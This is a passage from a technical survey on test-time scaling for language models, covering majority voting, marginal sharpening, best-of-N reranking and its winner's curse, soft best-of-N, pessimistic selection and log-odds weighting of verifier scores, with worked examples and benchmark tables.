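In the running example, the gap between B and A is D = 0.2, so for N = 100 the bound is exp(−2), or 13.5%, which is ten times the actual probability of about 1.3%. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a sharper bound, exp(−N(√p₁ − √p₂)²), which uses the two marginals p₁ and p₂ rather than only the gap between them. With 100 traces, this is 7.9% for marginals of 0.50 and 0.30, but only 0.05% for 0.25 and 0.05. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, but in the second case most traces vote for neither answer, so the difference in votes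 is less noisy.

The bound for the whole vote is the sum of the bounds for each of the leader's competitors. With two competitors, as in the running example, the version in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* guarantees that a vote over 100 traces returns B at least 73% of the time. Wu and colleagues instead multiply by the number of all possible answer strings up to a maximum length, which is enough to prove convergence but makes the bound too loose to help choose N. With answers of up to ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^47 strings, and at D = 0.2 the bound drops below 1 only after about 5,400 traces.

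Voting does need on the order of 1/D² traces when the gap D is small, though. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* considers two answers with probabilities (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2, and shows that for small D a vote with no more than 1/D² traces still fails with some fixed probability. This threshold is 25 traces for a gap of 0.2 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02. On a benchmark, the constant c in Wu and colleagues' theorems therefore depends on the question whose top two answers are closest in probability. A voting curve can look flat after 50 traces because the vote has settled on most questions, even though a few near-ties would take thousands of traces to settle.

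Stopping early on easy questions saves computation. The method in *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) updates a statistical estimate after every trace and stops once the evidence that the leading answer is the model's most probable one passes a threshold, for which three agreeing answers may be enough. On MATH-500, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, an average of 3 traces matched the accuracy of a fixed 10, and an average of about 10 matched that of a fixed 100. Early stopping reduces the number of traces needed to reach the limiting accuracy of majority voting, but doesn't change that accuracy.

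### When more traces make the vote worse

In the running example, a single trace gives the correct answer A 30% of the time. A majority vote returns A only about 7% of the time with 40 traces and 1% with 100, because adding traces makes the wrong answer B more likely to win.

Bay and Yearick call the limit of voting the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value. They measured it on 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at each MATH-500 problem. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and at least one attempt was right for 88% of the problems, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 attempts. The model got more than half of its attempts right on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the correct answer was the most common one without being a majority.

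The accuracy of a majority vote depends as much on how the wrong answers are distributed as on how many there are. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) draw 9 responses at random for a vote from a pool of 20, of which 8 are correct. The vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong responses all agree, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. Both cases look the same in a log that records only which responses were correct, so such a log isn't enough to determine how well voting would have worked.

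Bay and Yearick suggest that additional votes stop helping once N is around the effective number of answers, 1/Σ_a m(a|x)², which has a median of about 13 in their MATH-500 data. This is a poor stopping rule when the leading answers have similar probabilities. If two answers have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the effective number is about 2, but reliably detecting the gap of 0.02 takes thousands of traces.

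Accuracy across a benchmark can rise and then fall as the number of traces grows. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Accuracy is 62.5% with one trace and 68% with nine, because accuracy on the easier questions rises quickly. It falls to 58% with 101 traces and approaches 50% as more are added. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) credits earlier work with discovering such reversals and shows that some mixtures of difficulty produce infinitely many.

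The limit is higher for stronger models. From at least 80 answers per problem, Komiyama and colleagues estimate a limit of 90.0% for GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, or 27 of its 30 problems. A vote over five traces got 85.4%. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 had a limit of 73.0%, yet a mixture of the two models reached 93.3%. Mixing works because it changes the marginal distribution over answers, and a wrong answer that is common from one model may be rare from the other. However, Komiyama and colleagues chose the best proportions using the correct answers to these same problems. When they set the proportions on AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

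### Sharpening traces and sharpening the marginal

The goal of majority voting is always to select the most probable answer. A softer alternative is to raise the probabilities to a power α greater than 1, rescale them to sum to one, and sample from the result. This is called sharpening because it shifts probability toward outcomes that were already likely. The result depends on whether one sharpens before or after adding up the probabilities of the traces that lead to each answer.

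Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete outputs, trace and answer together. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this reverses which answer is more likely. Three traces with probability 0.2 each lead to answer a, and one trace with probability 0.4 leads to b.

| | Support for a | Support for b |
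|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Square each trace, then add | 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Add the traces, then square | 0.6² = 0.36 | 0.16 |

After rescaling, answer *a* has 43% of the probability if the trace probabilities are squared and 69% if the marginal is squared. Sharpening whole traces penalises an answer for having many derivations, as does weighting the vote by p(z|x). Sharpening the marginal never changes the order of the answers, and as α increases it approaches the choice that majority voting makes with unlimited traces.

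It therefore has the same ceiling. In the running example, squaring the marginal increases B's probability from 50% to 66%, and taking the fourth power increases it to 87%.

### Marginal sharpening

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, found a way to approximate this second kind of sharpening when α is a whole number K. Since the marginal is an average over traces, its K-th power is an average over K independent traces:

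m(a|x)^K = E[p(a|x,z₁) × p(a|x,z₂) × … × p(a|x,z_K)]

When each trace fully determines its answer, every factor is 0 or 1, and the right-hand side is the probability that K independent traces all end in a. One could sample exactly from the sharpened marginal by drawing K traces and starting over unless they all end in the same answer. In the running example, this happens 38% of the time with two traces and 7% of the time with four, so the method quickly becomes impractical as K grows. It also fails for long answers such as programs, because two traces rarely produce identical text.

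Arzhantsev and colleagues instead have all the traces write one answer jointly. The model first writes S groups of K traces and stops each one where the answer would begin. For every possible next token v of the shared answer, the program multiplies together the K probabilities that the traces in a group give to v, and then averages the products over the groups:

q(v) ∝ Σ_s w_s Π_i p(v | x, z_i^(s), answer so far)

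The weight w_s is proportional to the probability that group s gave to the answer so far. The program draws a token from q, appends it to the answer and repeats.

This rule omits a factor that the exact calculation includes, namely how well the traces in a group could agree on the rest of the answer after v. Suppose two traces both give the first token u a probability of 0.6 and v a probability of 0.4. After u their possible continuations are completely different, and after v they agree. The exact method would always choose v, because no complete answer beginning with u has nonzero probability under both traces. The token-level rule picks u with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, and then has to continue an answer on which the traces conflict.

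As a check, Arzhantsev and colleagues ran a version that needs more compute but partly restores the missing factor, using Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems. Both versions produced usable code for 62 problems. The programs were identical for 41 of these, differed only in names or imports for 15, and had the same logic for the other 6. This is reassuring for code, but they report no similar check for mathematics.

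The main comparison used three sizes of Qwen3, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Majority voting and marginal sharpening (K = 4, S = 8) each used 32 traces. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. HumanEval+ consists of short Python functions.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Single sample | 80.6 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| 1.7B | Power sampling | 76.2 | 71.3 | 23.4 |
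| 1.7B | Majority vote | 92.0 | 75.6 | 22.9 |
| 1.7B | Marginal sharpening | 90.4 | 76.2 | 26.9 |
| 4B | Single sample | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| 4B | Power sampling | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| 4B | Majority vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| 4B | Marginal sharpening | 84.2 | 91.5 | 30.9 |
| 8B | Single sample | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| 8B | Majority vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| 8B | Marginal sharpening | 92.8 | 86.0 | 34.9 |

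(For the 4B model's power sampling on MATH-500, the full results give 64.8 instead of 69.4. Power sampling was too slow to finish with the 8B model.)

On mathematics, the plain vote beat marginal sharpening by 0.4 to 1.6 points, as expected, since a sharpened distribution still sometimes returns a less likely answer. On LiveCodeBench, marginal sharpening beat the vote by 3.5 to 4.0 points. Other splits of the 32 traces between K and S gave similar results.

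The advantage of marginal sharpening over power sampling is mostly speed. Power sampling repeatedly rewrites parts of a single output, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the output's length. For the 4B model on HumanEval+ at the full token limit, power sampling took 115 minutes per problem, while marginal sharpening took 3 minutes.

### Separate exponents for traces and answers

In October 2026, Wang, Deng and colleagues combined the two kinds of sharpening, with a separate exponent for each. Their method raises each trace's probability to a power α_Z, adds up the results for each answer, and raises each sum to a power α_A. When α_Z = 1, the target is the same as in marginal sharpening.

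For long traces, the trace exponent has to stay very close to 1. If one trace has a log-probability of −1,000 and another −1,400, an exponent of 1.005 multiplies the first one's relative weight by e², or about 7.4. Wang, Deng and colleagues used trace exponents from 1.001 to 1.25 and answer exponents from 1.5 to 8.

The method also avoids the token-level shortcut. It generates 16 traces, draws 32 complete answers from them, and calculates the probability of each answer under all 16 traces. The weighted average of these probabilities estimates the answer's marginal probability. The method then picks one of the 32 answers at random, with weights equal to the estimated marginal raised to the power α_A − 1. The exponent is α_A − 1 rather than α_A because likely answers already appear more often among the 32.

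This beat single samples, a fast form of power sampling, and marginal sharpening in all twelve combinations of three models and four benchmarks. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 0.3 to 10.1 points. An experiment with Qwen3-8B on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 separates the effects of the two exponents.

| Trace exponent | Answer exponent | Accuracy (%) | At least one of 32 answers correct (%) |
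|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5 | 82.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 76.9 | 82.8 |
| 1.005 | 1 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| 1.005 | 4 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| 1.005, traces in eight separate groups | 4 | 76.8 | 81.7 |

Sharpening the answers alone did as well as anything else. Sharpening the traces improved the average answer but lost some of the correct ones, and splitting the traces into independent groups mostly undid that loss. With a slower, more careful sampler, mild trace sharpening raised the HumanEval score slightly, from 95.1% to 96.6%.

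With exponents of 1 and 4, the method had the same target as the marginal sharpening baseline but got 77.2% of the AIME problems right, compared with 71.7% for the baseline. The gain therefore probably comes from scoring whole answers instead of building an answer token by token. In the running example, all four traces in a group agree only 7% of the time, and 55% of the time none of eight such groups is unanimous. When no group is unanimous, the token-level rule depends on the tiny probabilities that each trace leaves for the other traces' answers, which may be little better than noise.

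The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it omits majority voting, although three of the four benchmarks have easily matched answers and voting was the stronger method on mathematics in Arzhantsev and colleagues' tests. Second, the exponents varied with the model and benchmark, while marginal sharpening had a fixed exponent of 4.

### Which answers count as the same

A vote needs a rule for deciding when two traces agree. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) lists this as one of two conditions for voting to work. The other is that the correct group of agreeing traces is more probable than any other group. In open-ended writing every response is different, so all the counts are 1 and the vote is a random choice.

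For mathematics, programs usually extract the final boxed expression and test whether two expressions are symbolically equal. For multiple-choice questions, they compare letters. The extractor has to suit the answer format. Bay and Yearick report no voting results for one large set of MATH solutions because their extractor read only plain numbers. Gui and colleagues insist that the rule for matching answers must not use the answer key. If a program merges all responses that match the key but counts equivalent wrong answers separately, the measured accuracy of voting will be too high.

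Matching fails for code, because two programs can implement the same algorithm with different names, loops or helper functions. Arzhantsev and colleagues' table shows the effect, with voting over 32 traces adding 8.7 to 13.9 points to a single sample's score on MATH-500 but only 0.2 to 1.3 on LiveCodeBench. One remedy is to run all the programs on the same inputs and treat those with the same outputs as one answer, which requires suitable inputs but not the correct outputs. Another is to have a language model judge which response agrees best with the others, as in universal self-consistency.

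Arzhantsev and colleagues present marginal sharpening as a solution because it doesn't compare finished strings. It helps because a trace can give some probability to a program that it wouldn't have written itself. But the marginal being sharpened is still over strings. If a correct algorithm has a total probability of 0.6, divided equally among three ways of writing it, and a wrong program has 0.4, squaring gives the correct algorithm a total weight of 0.12 and the wrong program 0.16, as it did for traces. The token-level shortcut may accidentally reduce this effect. If the three versions start with the same token, and the wrong program starts with a different one, the rule compares 0.36 with 0.16 there and favours the correct algorithm.

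Majority voting is a poor way to choose between proofs. All attempts to prove a given theorem end in the same statement, so counting conclusions can't separate valid proofs from invalid ones. Agreement between the steps is also a poor guide, because two valid proofs may use entirely different lemmas. When the proofs are in a formal language, a proof assistant can check each one, and a single proof that passes is enough, however rare it is. Proofs in ordinary language have to be chosen using a score for each one.

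## Reranking as keeping only the top-scored trace

Reranking samples N traces, scores each with a verifier, and returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace, breaking ties at random. It needs only a score for each attempt, so it works for proofs and programs as well as for short answers. Montgomery and colleagues note that a strong verifier can use reranking to find correct answers that are too rare to win a vote.

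Reranking returns the answer of the single highest-scored trace, so it does not estimate the answer marginal or the posterior share. In the sample of 40 traces used earlier, it returns B because one B trace scores 0.99, and it would still return B if the other 39 traces all ended in A. An answer that the model reaches often has more chances at the highest score, but only its best trace counts toward its support.

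Keeping only the top-scored trace is the right rule for an exact checker. If correct traces score 1 and wrong ones score 0, one passing trace is enough, and accuracy equals coverage. Few checkers are exact, though. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases. Suppose one program in 1,000 is correct and passes the tests, and one in 1,000 of the wrong programs also passes. About half of the passing programs are then wrong, so accuracy can't rise above about 50% however many programs the model writes.

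### The distribution of the returned trace

For reranking to return a particular trace, one of the N draws must produce it and the other N − 1 must all score lower. Let s(z) be the score of trace z, and F(s) the probability that a new trace from the model scores at most s. If scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, the returned trace has the density

q_N(z) = N p(z|x) F(s(z))^(N−1)

With N = 16, reranking makes a trace near the top of the score range almost 16 times as likely as under the prior, and a trace with the median score about 0.0005 times as likely.

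In the correctness posterior, the corresponding factor is V(z)/Z, which doesn't depend on N. Adding traces therefore brings a weighted vote closer to a fixed target, but it changes the distribution that reranking draws from. The factor in q_N also depends only on how traces rank, so reranking doesn't need calibrated scores as long as the order is right at the top.

The KL divergence of q_N from the prior is the average logarithm of N F^(N−1) over returned traces. For these traces F has the density N u^(N−1) between 0 and 1, and the average of log u under that density is −1/N. The divergence is therefore

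log N − (N − 1)/N

or 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 3.62 at N = 100. Many papers used this formula as an exact value for language models until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. A model's outputs are discrete, and if no two have the same score, the exact probability of returning z is F(s(z))^N − F₋(s(z))^N, where F₋ is the probability of a strictly lower score. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the verifier prefers one of them. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

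Beirami and colleagues also prove that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. The formula is therefore accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice in the sample, as with long reasoning traces that all have different scores. It is less accurate when scores tie, as in the running example, which has only four distinct scores. At N = 16, the formula gives 1.84 nats for that example, but the actual divergence is 1.27 nats, still much more than the 0.17 nats between the correctness posterior and the prior.

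### Reranking in the running example

In the running example, one trace in a hundred is a B trace with a score of 0.99. Reranking returns A if the sample contains none of these and at least one A trace. The first condition holds with probability 0.99^N. The probability that the sample contains neither kind is 0.69^N, so

accuracy = 0.99^N − 0.69^N

The table compares this with weighted voting on the same samples.

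| Traces | Reranking | Weighted voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 88% | 70% |
| 40 | 67% | about 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 500 | 0.7% | over 99.9% |

Reranking works better than weighted voting up to about 20 traces, because a single A trace outranks any number of ordinary B traces. In a weighted vote, A needs enough traces to outweigh them. Reranking is most accurate at N = 10. Beyond that, nearly every sample already contains an A trace, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of including one of the mistaken scores.

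### Accuracy and the ROC curve

The verifier in this example is very good at comparing traces. A randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 98.6% of the time, because only one wrong trace in 70 scores 0.99. This percentage is the area under the verifier's ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve. The curve plots R(f), the fraction of correct traces that reach a score threshold, against f, the fraction of wrong traces that reach it. Both fractions rise from 0 to 1 as the threshold is lowered.

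Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, consider a single question on which every response is either right or wrong. They prove that the accuracy of reranking then depends only on this curve and on p, the fraction of responses that are right:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) N ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

where ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − R(f))

Here ψ(f) is the probability that a random trace falls below the threshold, so the subtracted term is the best-of-N density added up over all wrong traces. In the running example, the formula gives 0.99^N − 0.69^N again. For a perfect verifier, R(f) is 1 everywhere and the formula gives the coverage.

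At N = 2, accuracy depends only on p and the area under the curve, and in the running example it is 50.4%. As N grows, the part of the curve near the origin, which describes the highest scores, matters more and more. If R′(0) is the slope there, accuracy tends to

p R′(0) / [p R′(0) + 1 − p]

The slope measures how much more common the highest scores are among correct traces than among wrong ones. If some correct traces outscore every wrong one, the limit is 1. In the running example, only wrong traces have the highest score, so the slope and the limit are both 0, even though the area is 98.6%.

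Dorner and colleagues also prove that accuracy never falls with N if the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. The curve is concave if, among traces for the same question, those with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. A verifier calibrated on each question separately meets this condition. The verifier in the running example may be calibrated over many questions, but that doesn't guarantee the condition holds for each one.

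Accuracy with a few traces is a poor guide to accuracy with many. Dorner and colleagues show that for any number n and any verifier whose accuracy tends to something below 100% as traces are added, other verifiers could have almost the same accuracy up to n traces, but with accuracy that eventually tends to 0% or to 100%. Suppose the mistaken 0.99 in the running example occurred once in 100,000 traces instead of once in 100. Reranking would then be right 99.9% of the time with 100 traces, but less than 0.01% of the time with a million.

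Dorner and colleagues checked the formula by scoring 1,000 responses to each of a few GSM8K questions, using Qwen3 and Llama models both to answer and to verify. The predicted accuracies closely matched those of simulated reranking. The ROC curves and the simulations came from the same responses, so the match is stronger evidence that the formula is correct than that it can predict results on new samples. On one question, the verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 but different accuracy at larger N.

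They also studied a rule that draws traces one at a time and returns the first whose score reaches a fixed threshold. The rejection sampler described earlier instead accepts each trace with probability V(z). Reranking always draws N traces, even if the first is excellent. When the ROC curve is concave, the threshold rule is at least as accurate as reranking for the same average number of traces, and both approach the same accuracy as that number grows.

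The curve in the running example isn't concave, but a threshold of 0.80 works well there. It accepts 31% of traces, and 30 of every 31 accepted traces end in A, so accuracy is 97% with an average of 3.2 traces. A threshold of 0.81 would accept only the mistaken B traces. Such a rule therefore depends on choosing the threshold well, and is also hard to run in parallel.

### The winner's curse

In an auction, the highest bid tends to come from someone who has overestimated the item's value, an effect economists call the winner's curse. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect in reranking, where comparing more traces makes the top-scored one more likely to have an inflated score. When this makes the results worse, they call it reward hacking, a general term for exploiting the flaws in a measure of quality.

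Khalaf and colleagues replace each score with its percentile u among the model's outputs and treat true quality as a function of u. The percentile of the top-scored output among N samples has density N u^(N−1). If quality rises with u and then falls, the average quality of the top-scored output has at most one peak as N grows. They state this one-peak result for any bounded measure of quality, but quality that rises and falls repeatedly can produce several peaks. In the running example, traces below the 69th percentile are wrong, those from the 69th to the 99th are right, and the top 1% are wrong, so the single peak is at N = 10.

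The HedgeTune method solves for the N at which true quality peaks, but it needs a set of outputs whose true quality is known. The scores alone aren't enough to find this N, because the average winning score keeps rising after quality has started to fall. The best N also varies between questions, so using one N for a whole benchmark is a compromise.

As N grows, accuracy eventually rises or falls depending on whether correct or incorrect traces have the heavier upper tail of scores. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to distinguish three cases: the correct tail dominates, the incorrect tail dominates, or the two are balanced. They find that when scores are normally distributed, incorrect responses can dominate the upper tail even with a lower mean score, if their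 variance is large enough.

For example, suppose that half of all traces are correct and that scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct traces and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. Half of the correct traces score above 1, compared with a quarter of the wrong ones. Above 3, the fractions are equal, at 2.3% each. Above 4, wrong traces are nearly three times as common as correct ones, and this ratio keeps growing at higher scores. A verifier can therefore be informative about most traces but misleading about the few that score highest in a large sample. Yano and Ishibashi propose a test to estimate when further sampling is likely to do harm.

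### Soft best-of-N

One way to reduce the influence of the highest score is to choose a trace at random, with a preference for high scores. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws N traces and returns trace i with probability

exp(s_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/λ)

where λ is a temperature. For a fixed sample, this becomes reranking as λ approaches 0, and a uniformly random choice as λ grows without limit.

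For a fixed λ, the distribution of the returned trace converges to

p(z|x) exp(s(z)/λ) / Σ_z′ p(z′|x) exp(s(z′)/λ)

as N grows. With log V as the score, these targets are the α family from earlier, with α = 1/λ, and λ = 1 gives the correctness posterior.

The same paper proves that the KL divergence between the target and the distribution at finite N is at most log(1 + CV²/N), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of exp(s/λ) divided by its mean. The 1/N rate can't be improved in general. In the running example, with s = log V and λ = 1, CV² is 0.36 and the bound at N = 40 is about 0.009 nats.

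Convergence is slow when λ is small. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper gives the bound sinh²(1/(2λ))/N. This is 0.27/N at λ = 1 but about 5,500/N at λ = 0.1. At low temperatures nearly all of the target's probability is on the few highest-scoring traces, so the sample has to be large enough to contain them.

With s = log V and temperature λ = 1, soft best-of-N is the resampling described earlier, which returns A 56% of the time in the limit. At λ = 0.22, which is close to the best value for this example, it returns A 91% of the time. That is slightly better than reranking at its peak, and it doesn't decline as N grows. At a much lower λ, the mistaken B traces would dominate in the limit.

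Khalaf and colleagues use soft best-of-N to guard against inflated scores. In one test, they took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between score and true quality for the highest-scoring ones. With only the top 5% reversed, and with about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N at a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than reranking. Tuning the temperature, like choosing N, requires examples of known quality.

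They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has one parameter instead of two. It reranks a random number of responses, equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the scores are percentiles, the result is within 0.007 nats of the exponentially weighted target with the same average score. Best-of-Poisson can therefore substitute for soft best-of-N and takes little compute, but it has to be tuned in the same way.

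### Bounds from the average error

The ROC results require knowledge of how the verifier ranks traces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only a limit on its mean squared error,

ε² = Σ_z p(z|x) (score − true reward)²

and ask how far the expected true reward of the returned output can fall below that of some better distribution. They call this shortfall the regret. Their bound also depends on a coverage coefficient C, which is the average ratio of a trace's probability under the better distribution to its probability under the prior. If the better distribution is the prior restricted to correct traces, C is 1/p. For rewards between 0 and 1 and N sufficiently large compared with C, the regret of reranking is at most a constant times

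C log(1/ε)/N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows, because good traces become more likely to appear. The second term rises because reranking can make a trace up to N times as likely as it is under the prior, so the mean squared error among returned traces can be as high as Nε², a typical error of ε√N. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the regret grows like ε√N, up to logarithmic factors.

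The mean squared error is a poor indicator of this. In the running example, where the true reward is 1 for correct traces and 0 for wrong ones, ε² is 0.068. The mistaken B traces contribute only a seventh of that, and most of the rest comes from ordinary B traces, whose errors do not harm reranking.

Even with the best N, the regret of reranking can be of order ε^(2/3), while the lowest regret any method can guarantee is of order ε. For ε = 0.01, these are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. The difference disappears when the largest ratio between the better distribution and the prior is close to the average ratio. This happens when answers are simply right or wrong, because every correct trace then has the same ratio, 1/p. For such questions, reranking with a well-chosen N is close to optimal.

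Whether reranking is close to optimal also depends on the measure of success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces expected reward with win rate, which is how often the returned response beats one from a competing distribution. By that measure, reranking is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a method that achieves the lower regret, which they call inference-time pessimism. It aims to sample from the prior multiplied by

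max(score − t, 0) / β

where β controls how cautious the method is, and the cutoff t makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program first draws N traces to estimate t. It then goes through a set of traces and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If it accepts none, it returns one more trace drawn from the prior.

The correctness posterior is the member of this family with β equal to Z, the average score. In that case, t is 0 and the weight is V(z)/Z. A smaller β raises the cutoff and concentrates the distribution on higher scores. In the running example, A has probability 56% at β = 0.427 and 96% at β = 0.163, which excludes all traces that score 0.28 or less. If β is below about 0.002, only the mistaken B traces are left.

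For a fixed β, the guarantee on regret holds for every sufficiently large N, so extra samples can't push performance below it. The number of samples and the degree of caution are separate settings here, whereas in reranking N determines both. The β that gives the best guarantee depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

Huang and colleagues tested reranking and pessimism on GSM8K with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. Reranking 8,192 responses lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response, while pessimism with the best β raised it by 0.9%. With two larger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%. Many of the differences across their experiments weren't statistically significant. They suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong.

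Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method is too conservative, because it penalises every unusual response whether or not its score is likely to be wrong. They keep reranking but subtract a penalty from each score. To calculate the penalty, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those on which the reward model is reliable. This would help in the running example only if the network's prediction errors were large on the mistaken B traces.

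Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the responses, and the penalty was trained only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the percentage of problems solved at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Score used for reranking | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

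The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and somewhat improved the best result. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, picking the most typical response without using the reward model worked better than combining typicality with the reward score. The reward model's scores evidently made the selection worse on those questions, and the penalty only partly offset their effect.

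## Choosing an answer from weighted traces

The answer with the largest total weight isn't always the one most likely to be right, even with a calibrated verifier and unlimited traces.

### What the largest total measures

An answer's total score, divided by the number of traces sampled, estimates the answer's marginal probability times the average score of its traces. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) writes weighted voting as frequency times mean score. Suppose one answer has a marginal probability of 0.6 and a 0.3 probability of being right, while another has a marginal probability of 0.2 and a 0.7 probability of being right. If each trace's score is the probability that its answer is right, the products are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Weighted voting picks the first answer, although the second is more than twice as likely to be right.

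The mass of 0.18 is the chance that a new trace from the model ends in the first answer and is correct. Someone who needs the right answer should choose the second, but the first is the better choice for a bet that is won only if the next trace reaches the chosen answer and that answer is right.

If a trace counts as correct when its final answer is correct, traces that share an answer are either all correct or all incorrect. Ten such traces that each score 0.3 add up to 3, which is the expected number of correct traces, though the actual number is either ten or zero. The probability that the shared answer is correct stays at 0.3 however many traces reach it.

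In *Trust, But Verify*, the model checks its own solutions and scores each 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). To avoid totals of zero, the method adds 2 to the sum of the scores and 4 to their number before computing the mean. If the mean covers only an answer's own traces, an answer with five failed traces totals 5 × 2/9, or 1.11, and beats an answer with a single passing trace, which totals 1 × 3/5, or 0.6.

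### Three rules and their assumptions

Choosing the highest score is best if each score already reflects all the evidence, including how many traces agree. Kim and colleagues' Multi-Sequence Verifier is designed to produce such scores, but a verifier that scores one trace at a time can't account for agreement.

Majority voting is best if the scores carry no evidence about which answer is right. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) study voters who choose among K options. They assume that the voters are independent given the right answer, and that each voter's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If all the voters are also equally accurate, and better than random guessing, no other rule has a higher expected accuracy than majority voting. They apply this result to repeated samples from one model.

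If the traces are independent evidence and differ in reliability, the best rule adds up their log-odds of being right. Shapley and Grofman derived this in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* for a choice between two options that are equally likely beforehand. A voter who is right with probability p gets a weight of log[p/(1 − p)], so one voter with p = 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and two voters with p = 0.7 have a combined weight of 1.69. If the first disagrees with the other two, the first is right 62% of the time, but adding up the probabilities would favour the other two by 1.4 to 0.9. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* extends the result from votes to any kind of input, such as a degree of belief, so it also covers a verifier's scores.

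### Deriving the log-odds weight

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, combine the evidence from the answers with the evidence from the scores. Let q be the probability that a trace reaches the right answer to this question, and let m be the number of candidate answers (not the marginal m(a|x)). Their derivation makes three assumptions:

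- Each candidate is equally likely to be right before anyone sees the traces.
- Given the right answer, the traces and their scores are independent of one another.
- A wrong trace is equally likely to end in any of the m − 1 wrong answers.

Suppose answer a is correct. Each trace that ends in a contributes a factor of q × P(score | correct) to the probability of the whole sample, and every other trace contributes a factor of (1 − q)/(m − 1) × P(score | incorrect).

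To compare candidates, divide this product by what it would be if every trace were wrong. That divisor is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one wins. The traces that don't end in a cancel, and each trace that does end in a leaves the ratio of its two factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each trace has the weight

w = log[P(score | correct) / P(score | incorrect)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)]

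The most probable answer is the one whose traces have the largest total.

The first term is what the score adds to the weight, and it is zero if correct and incorrect traces are equally likely to get any given score. The second term is the weight that Ai and colleagues derive for a voter of accuracy q. It is positive when q is above 1/m, the accuracy of a random guess. If the scores are uninformative and q is above 1/m, every trace has the same positive weight, so the rule is majority voting.

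The weight also has a simple form in terms of the correctness weight V. If V is calibrated for this particular question, Bayes' rule makes the odds V/(1 − V) equal to q/(1 − q) times the ratio of the two score probabilities. So

w = log[V/(1 − V)] + log(m − 1)

which is negative whenever V is below 1/m. A trace counts against its own answer if it is less likely to be correct than a random guess among the candidates.

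### A worked case

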